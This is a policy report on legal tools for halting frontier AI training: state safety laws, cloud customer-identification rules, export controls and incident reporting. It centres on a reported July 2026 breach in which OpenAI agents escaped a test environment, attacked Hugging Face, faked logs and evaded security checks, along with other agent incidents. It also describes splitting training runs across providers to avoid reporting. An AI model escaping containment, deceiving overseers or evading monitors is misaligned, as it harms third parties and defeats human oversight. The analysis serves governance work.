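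An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. States have kept legislating. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days after Trump issued an order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Illinois acted seven months later, despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration.

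Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* described the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, since companies will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

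SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports, and New York's law has a similar provision. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, uses many of the same definitions as the state laws, so developers might find a federal replacement familiar.

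A federal override of the state laws could help or hinder a halt, depending on what replaced them. A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal replacement would remove the quarterly summaries and the protection for safety staff. A federal statute that required notice of training runs would be far more useful than all three state laws, partly because the federal government is better placed to act on the information.

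### What the state laws would add to a halt

The first requirement is a current list of training runs, but the laws provide only a list of companies. On the day of a halt, officials could use New York's register to identify most of the large American developers and call a named person at each. The quarterly summaries might point to powerful internal models. Officials would have to ask each company what it was training that day, unless New York's office had already used its rule-making power to require companies to report this.

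The laws do nothing to meet the second requirement, a register of chips, or the fourth, cutting off compute. They place no duties on cloud companies or data centre owners unless those companies are also frontier developers. California came close to meeting both requirements when its legislature passed SB 1047, and a state that wanted to prepare for a halt could start from that bill.

None of the three laws meets the third requirement, the legal power to stop a training run. A state could try to fine a company for breaking its own promise to pause, but $1 million or $3 million is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier run, so a company that expected to gain from finishing would pay the fine.

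Employees and auditors could help with the fifth requirement, checking that a stop holds. If a company secretly resumed training after a federal halt order, an employee in California could report the breach under the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who disclose violations of federal law. SB 53 would also protect safety staff if they believed the run was dangerous enough to qualify. From 2028, Illinois's law will also create a small profession of auditors who know how frontier developers keep their records. A federal agency could hire them to inspect computing logs during a halt, but its power to do so would have to come from another source.

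New York requires a foreign developer with enough revenue to register if its frontier models operate in the state. This helps a little with the sixth requirement, reaching abroad, because the state could then contact the company about a training run in another country, though it would have no means of stopping the run.

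## Proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers

The state laws largely leave out cloud companies, although a company that rents out chips could readily disconnect them. Customer identification rules, also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, would require cloud companies to verify and record who rents their computers, as banks do when someone opens an account. The US government has been working on such a rule since January 2021. The Commerce Department published a full proposal three years later, including a power to bar some foreign customers, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

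### From hacking to AI training

The proposal began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order was aimed at hackers and didn't mention AI. According to its text in the Federal Register, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can get the records. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", in which a company rents out processing, storage and networks and the customer runs its own software on them.

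Executive Order 14110 added AI in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to make American cloud providers report any foreign person who rented computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American computing power. Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

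Before opening an account, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and record where the customer would use the service. It would also have to check the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. Each provider could design its own checks as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

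Providers would also send Commerce a certification every year, with a list of their foreign resellers and a description of the tools they use to detect large training runs. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix problems with its identity checks would have to drop the reseller within 30 days.

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million in total. The range is wide partly because Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud computing, so it estimated that the rule could affect from 25 to 1,837 firms. But it noted that four large providers dominated the market. That concentration would help in a halt, because officials could reach much of the country's rented computing power through a few companies.

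### Reports of training by foreign customers

A provider would have to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 calendar days, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). The duty depends on what the provider knows, but Commerce's definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A provider that rented 100,000 networked chips to one customer for a month would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the training run.

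The reports could arrive perhaps months before training, because Commerce's definition of a transaction includes proposed transactions. The 15-day reporting period might therefore begin while the customer was still negotiating a contract. Providers with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but they would still have to file the training reports.

At a minimum, the report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Commerce asked for comments on what else to require. For a halt, the most useful addition would be the data centre's address, which the provider would know and the customer might not.

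Commerce put off setting the technical threshold. Until it set one, Executive Order 14110 required a report only if a training run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster large enough to be reportable itself. A foreign developer could therefore have avoided a report by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

### The power to bar accounts

The proposed rule would let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" on foreign customers, which come closer to a power to cut off compute than anything in the reporting rules. One measure applies to a country and could prohibit anyone located there from holding an account with an American provider, or set conditions on those accounts. The other applies to a particular foreign person. Since the Secretary could impose conditions as well as bans, a measure might in principle let a customer keep its website running but limit the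 number of AI chips it could rent.

To use either measure, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that foreigners were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. To apply a measure to a country, the Secretary would have to find that a significant number of people or companies there were offering or obtaining the services for that purpose. To apply one to a particular person, the Secretary would have to find a pattern of such conduct. The Secretary would also have to consult other departments and consider the effect on American providers and legitimate business. A measure would last up to a year, and the Secretary could extend it.

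This test makes the power poorly suited to halting AI training. Commerce defines malicious cyber activity as unauthorised attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. A foreign company that trains a very large model for ordinary commercial use isn't doing that, even if the model might become dangerous. Commerce could still stop the company by barring every customer in its country, if enough hackers there used American servers. But a court might object if it found Commerce's real purpose was to stop AI training.

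The rule would also let Commerce recommend steps to a provider that risked helping a foreign customer train a dangerous model. The provider could decline, but Commerce would count the refusal against it when deciding which companies to assess.

The proposal is unclear about how soon a special measure would take effect. In its explanation, Commerce gives 30 days after it publishes its finding. The draft text would impose the measure immediately but also gives providers a 180-day grace period. Under Executive Order 13984, the 180 days start when the final identity-check rules are issued, so they would cause no delay once those rules were 180 days old. Before its provider had to act, a customer with 100,000 chips could complete one run of 10^26 operations under the 30-day version, or six if Commerce counted the 180 days from each finding.

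Once a measure was in force, the provider would have a strong reason to obey it, because violating the rule could lead to civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions.

### What remains of the proposal

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he ended its instructions on training reports and foreign resellers, but he did not revoke his own earlier order, Executive Order 13984. The House document *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 presidential message to Congress, still lists that order among the amendments to the national emergency on cyberattacks.

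Commerce therefore still has a basis for the identity checks and the special measures. It could also try to restore the training reports, because Executive Order 13984 lets it use emergency economic powers to carry out the order's purposes. That argument would be strongest for models that are good at hacking and weak for models that worried officials for other reasons.

There was no public sign of a final rule by early December 2026, so American cloud companies don't have to follow any of these provisions. A finished draft would save the government some time if it wanted the rule now. But Commerce expected to give providers up to a year to comply, which is far too long for a halt that has already begun.

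### The case for using cloud providers

While Commerce was still working on its proposal, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for a scheme built around AI training. It would cover only customers whose total compute exceeded a high threshold. Providers would verify these customers' identities, keep records, and report those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also require providers to refuse access.

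Egan and Heim's main argument is that renting out chips allows more control than selling them. A government can't recall a chip or control its use after export, but a cloud provider can restrict or end a customer's access at any time. Egan and Heim were writing about China, but the argument applies equally to an order to halt training. They also wanted providers to verify that customers are real legal entities, in case an AI system tries to rent computers for itself.

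*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by giving compute providers four roles. Securers protect models and infrastructure from theft and attack, and record keepers give officials information about who is using large amounts of compute. Verifiers check what customers claim about their activities, and enforcers act against customers who break the rules. Commerce's proposal would have made providers mainly record keepers, with some enforcement through the special measures. A halt would rely much more on verification and enforcement.

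### What a provider can observe

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the customer's software uses 40% of it:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can estimate this from its bills, which come to 21.6 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim point out that providers can convert chip-hours into operations, but must assume how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. At 30%, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^25. The provider could therefore tell on the day it signed the contract that a single training run of this size would probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 40% use, the run would cross that threshold on day 29.

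The provider could be less sure that the run would stay below 10^26. These chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic as with the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so a very efficient customer could in theory reach 1.6 × 10^26.

| Provider's records | What they show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Chip-hours and type of chip | How much of the chips' capacity the customer used |
| Network layout and traffic | Whether the chips work together as one cluster | Whether they train one large model or several smaller ones |
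| Power draw | When the chips are busy | Whether they are training a model or running a scientific simulation |
| Account details | Who pays, and where they log in from | What the model can do, and who will receive it |

These records are more informative together. For example, ten thousand chips that exchange data in a regular pattern for three months are probably training a large model. A customer that tried to hide its training would be harder to identify.

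A provider's ignorance about a customer's model matters less for a halt than for ordinary regulation, because an official who wants all large training to stop doesn't need to know whether a model can design weapons. The provider only has to know which customers have enough connected chips to train a large model, and it could then disconnect those customers or reduce their allocation. Some of them would be running simulations rather than training models, and they would need a quick way to get their chips back.

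### Who would escape the checks

Commerce's proposal would miss American developers, the customers that matter most in an American halt. The rule would no longer apply to an account once the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. American developers could therefore train models of any size on rented chips without a report. Commerce had little choice, because both executive orders concerned foreign customers. Egan and Heim propose a scheme that could include domestic developers, and they suggest that it could lay the groundwork for American safety rules.

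A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggest treating large in-house clusters as compute providers too, but they leave the details for further research. The developer could keep useful records of its chip use, but it would be checking itself. A cloud provider also has a conflict of interest when it has a stake in its customer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that disconnected a company it had invested in would lose rental income and damage its investment.

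Customers could also divide a training run between providers. A developer that wanted to use 10^26 FLOP could use 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with one provider, save a checkpoint and continue with the next, until it had used four. Copying a 5-terabyte checkpoint over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes little more than an hour. If the law set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, none of the four providers would have to report.

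Egan and Heim recommend that providers cooperate to stop customers from splitting their computing among several providers to stay under the reporting limit. They also ask the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking competition law. It would be simpler for every provider to report customers above a lower limit, such as 10^25 operations, to one government office that added up the totals. The office would still need good identity checks, because a developer could use a different shell company with each provider. The rules on beneficial owners would help link those companies.

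Finally, customers could avoid being identified by renting computing power abroad. Commerce's proposal doesn't treat the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. Some commenters had argued that including them would go beyond Executive Order 13984. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might still count as a foreign reseller, but a foreign company with its own data centre would have no obligations to Commerce under the proposal, even if the data centre was full of American chips.

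### Objections

In 2021, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that Executive Order 13984 could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users. This objection has some force against Commerce's proposal, which covers free trials and services far too small to train a frontier model, but much less against a scheme for large AI clusters. Such a scheme would check only customers that rent thousands of chips, and Egan and Heim note that providers already know how much compute each customer uses.

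Some cloud companies also told Commerce that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim accept that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would have this effect, and offer identification as a milder alternative that would let most customers stay. They also recommend that other countries adopt the same standards. Their reply is less convincing for a halt, since a customer that has just lost its chips has a strong reason to go elsewhere. American providers would lose business unless other governments joined in.

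Other commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because hackers know how to avoid them. A hacker can rent one server with a stolen credit card, but someone who needs 10,000 chips for three months has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, which makes a false identity much harder to maintain.

### Export controls and rented chips

US export controls may provide a way to regulate rented chips abroad. They restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that they don't clearly cover renting the same computing power. Cloud companies have assumed for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power isn't an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

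In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for close allies and caps for most others. The largest cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. To comply, they would have needed an accurate count of their chips by country, and that count would also have been a good start on a register.

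The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. On the same day, Commerce issued guidance warning that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of Chinese customers. Commerce also listed warning signs for exporters to look for. The guidance did not create a general duty to identify cloud customers, and it depends on a company knowing what a model is for, which a provider can't see.

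The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would go further. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let Commerce extend export controls to remote access to an item if its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that Commerce has no authority to require a licence for training a model remotely on American chips, and that the Senate version would close this gap. If Commerce's own guidance is right, that overstates the gap, but a clear statute would be easier to defend in court.

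The House passed RASA on 12 January 2026 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July, and by early December there was no public sign that it had become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. IAPS says the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and wants the Senate to broaden it.

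For a halt, a licence requirement would be better than the special measures in Commerce's 2024 proposal. Under the proposal, a foreign customer can rent chips until Commerce makes a finding about hacking, whereas a licence requirement makes the customer get permission first, which Commerce can refuse or later withdraw. A serious risk to national security also describes the reasons for a halt much better than a pattern of cyberattacks does.

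RASA would not create that system by itself, because Commerce would still have to write the rules. It also targets foreign access, particularly from countries such as China and Russia, so it would not let Commerce stop an American company from training a model on rented chips in Texas.

### What customer identification would add to a halt

Customer identification would help most with the fourth requirement, the ability to cut off compute. A provider that knows which customer is using which cluster can disconnect the right one within hours. Commerce's proposal doesn't require providers to prepare for this or to act that quickly. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, came closer because it would have required cluster operators to have shutdown procedures. A rule designed for a halt would cover American as well as foreign customers and require each provider to name a person who could carry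 out an order at any hour.

The proposals would provide only part of the third requirement, legal power to stop training. The special measures would let Commerce bar foreign customers connected with hacking, and RASA could let it refuse access on broader security grounds. Neither is in force or would apply to the American developers whose training runs a US government would need to stop first.

Training reports from providers would improve the list of runs in the first requirement because they don't depend on the developer's honesty. If a developer declared a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and its provider's bills implied three times as much, officials would know which run to ask about. The proposed rule would allow this comparison only for foreign developers that also had to report their own runs.

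The second requirement, a register of chips, needs more than customer records. Cloud providers know where their own chips are, but Commerce's 2024 proposal would not require them to report the locations. Executive Order 14110 did require locations in its reports on computing clusters. Even if the proposal required the same, a register built from cloud providers' reports would omit data centres that developers own.

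Providers could help more with the fifth requirement, checking that a stop holds. Their billing, network traffic and power records would show whether a disconnected customer had come back, and these records come from a company other than the one under the order. This evidence would be less reliable if the provider had invested in the customer, and a single provider could not tell whether the customer had resumed training with another provider.

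The sixth requirement is reach abroad, which the United States can extend in two ways. American providers could cut off the foreign resellers that depend on them. Many foreign data centres also depend on American chips, which can remain subject to export controls after they are sold. With RASA in force, Commerce might be able to require a licence before a Chinese company rented such chips in Malaysia. The data centre's owner would still have to comply, or the Malaysian government would have to compel it.

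## How the reporting laws applied to the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to report some incidents, and a breach in July 2026 tested both requirements. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, and others ran on a more advanced model that OpenAI had kept in-house.

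| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has breached its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it |
| 10 August | A California official tells a hearing that SB 53 did not require a report |
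| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the attack and of the company's discovery. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement the day after that discovery. The Commission's confirmation, reported in EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, came 12 days after the attack began. In 12 days, the cluster of 200,000 chips in the earlier examples could complete more than four-fifths of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

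According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. An official would have needed to hear about those signs to stop a dangerous run in time.

### The state definition, element by element

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Only California's law was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the breach and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

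Three of the definition's four categories require serious harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk that comes true counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial harm.

The remaining category is deception. To qualify under it, the breach had to involve a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

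Arnold and Llerena saw arguments for and against calling the agents' behavior deceptive. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

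The exception for evaluations probably didn't apply. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI meant to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. A model that can attack a company by itself is more dangerous than one that can't, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise the potential for harm in some way. A break-in with little damage is also far less serious than 50 deaths, so a developer could honestly decide that the breach did not meet this requirement.

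Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs 16 days later. Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the test because officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer must file one only if the deception occurred.

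SB 53 also might not cover the internal model's part in the breach, however dangerous the model was. The law covers incidents involving a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) notes in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) that public data doesn't confirm whether the internal model passed that threshold.

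California would have learned little even from a compulsory report. The state's form has four items, according to the legal database Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether internal use of a model was involved. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI's public statement came within 15 days and already covered most of the four items. Arnold and Llerena list what was still missing, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and when it planned to resume work on the models.

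### The EU duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that this duty might not have covered the breach because the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and never adapted the definition.

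A serious incident under that definition must lead to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Herbosch considers harm to property the only kind of harm that could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach, and "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

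The European Commission responded to this mismatch in its guidelines by extending the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to such a breach. A company could argue that these words cover only attacks on a model, not attacks by one. Herbosch answers that the Commission's examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment and is therefore the attacker. The Code also lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that signatories must manage. Herbosch's reading fits the duty's purpose better, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

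Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five days began when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, OpenAI had until 25 July to report the breach and met the deadline.

Another problem is that the Act's duties attach to models on the EU market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the breach was an internal model that it did not intend to release. The incident can still fall under the Act through GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, because a released model need only have contributed indirectly. Herbosch argues that once Sol brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to include the internal model in its report, since leaving it out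 would omit the most relevant information.

If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have relied on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release, though MLex reports that it is unclear how the exclusion applies once a model escapes from a closed test. The AI Office may therefore have learned about OpenAI's most dangerous internal model only because OpenAI happened to test it alongside a released one. To order a halt, officials would most need to know about unreleased models.

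### Which incidents reached the AI Office

The breach was one of several incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, and the company did not treat them all alike.

| Incident | When | Notice to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | OpenAI notified it by 23 July |
| Takeover of a dormant German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | OpenAI filed a report on an undisclosed date |
| Flood of packages on RubyGems, a registry of shared software | May | No formal report |
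| Breach of an Australian government health portal | June | OpenAI has not said |

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers counted 14,666 edits to the wiki by 3,103 agents, which used the site as a message board. OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September, 65 days after it ended. The Commission then acknowledged that it had a report but would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

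The amount of harm doesn't explain the difference. The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki takeover, whereas some of the RubyGems packages tried to steal users' credentials. If the Commission's extension covers attacks by models, RubyGems looks like the clearer case for a report. Herbosch suggests that OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly, and its wording allows that reading.

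A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, and The Next Web notes that no monitoring system had caught it.

### Who could have stopped the training

Suppose an official had wanted OpenAI to stop training its internal model on 21 July. California's Office of Emergency Services could receive a report, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate. He did, and in November he sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state currently has no power to shut a model down immediately.

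The European Commission couldn't use its enforcement powers until 2 August. Even then, banning sales of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have affected a model that OpenAI wasn't selling, and the research exclusion would have given OpenAI a strong defence against an order to stop training that unsold model.

American prosecutors might have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI thinks there is a respectable argument for applying it to such incidents, though courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. A conviction would come long after the training run had finished.

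OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In a separate incident at Anthropic, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

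OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. News reports called this a pause in training its latest models, but the phrase "with tool-use" may make it narrower. Pre-training doesn't ordinarily involve tools, so OpenAI could perhaps have continued it.

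These pauses suggest that a developer can stop large training runs quickly when it wants to, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the developer were unwilling. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop, for how long and on what conditions to restart. No authority was responsible for checking that the work had stopped, and competitors were free to continue.

Outside scrutiny of the breach also depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. During a halt, inspectors would need to decide for themselves which records to examine.

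### California's plans for a kill switch

On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order didn't change what developers must report. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law on four subjects:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
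- having such organisations check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss of control

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of this revived SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes the bill would have covered the breach.

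Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to prepare verified shutdown procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

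The state could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

This power would probably have done little about the Hugging Face breach. It is meant for cases where a developer can't or won't contain its own system, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents the same day it traced the attack to them. The power would be even less suited to a long halt across many companies, because the state would need evidence against each model and would have to lift each order when the immediate danger ended.

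Other parts of the package could be more useful for a halt. The state would be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A cap could restrict the development of new models before any caused an emergency, and the disclosures would help officials check whether developers were complying. Officials would still need a definition that separates a model designing its successor from one that helps engineers write code.

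None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has also promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, so the plans could survive even if the legislation doesn't pass before Newsom leaves.

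### Proposed changes to incident reporting

LawAI's amendments to SB 53 respond to Newsom's executive order. They mainly aim to make developers report events they can observe, rather than judge what those events imply about catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report any incident in which someone accesses unreleased weights without permission, a model gets around its controls or attacks other computers on its own, or critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. The duty would apply even if no harm resulted. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified as both a circumvention of controls and a cyberattack, without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive.

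The duty would also apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones, those still in training, and those below 10^26 operations. This would close the gap for the internal model in the breach. California could also learn about some unfinished models, but only after an incident involving them.

Large developers would send quarterly reports on catastrophic risks instead of the current summaries of internal-use assessments, and would send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially. They would have to say in the reports whether a model was likely to reach a dangerous capability. An official preparing a halt would probably learn more from these reports than from incident reports, but would still have to ask for the dates and location of each training run.

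LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and order a developer to investigate specific questions. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. With these powers, California could have investigated what OpenAI knew in May without needing the company to agree on the scope. The same experts could help check that training stays halted, if a separate law gave them that job.

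The office could also share reports with federal agencies and other states. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government will usually take the lead on serious national security risks, so a warning that stays in a state office is of limited use. They add that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it. Under such an agreement, an American government could learn from the EU about an incident that no American law required a company to report.

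Herbosch recommends that the EU's AI Office clarify when a cyberattack by a model is a serious incident and whether near misses count. He would also extend the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, although he doubts that the current AI Act allows this. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, cites the example of aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

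### Objections to broader reporting

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A small office could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, and LawAI's proposal to include near misses would increase the number of reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that a broad reporting duty is reasonable as long as each report is short, and that officials should be able to drop categories of incident once they understand them. This argument is weaker for LawAI's full proposal, which combines broad triggers with detailed quarterly reports and investigations.

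Short deadlines could also take staff away from containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena would let a developer send a brief notice first and a full account later. This would also suit a halt order, because officials could start asking questions the day they received the notice.

Companies may also look less carefully for problems if finding one creates paperwork. SB 53 already has this weakness, because developers choose which internal-use assessments to make and then send summaries of them to the state. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

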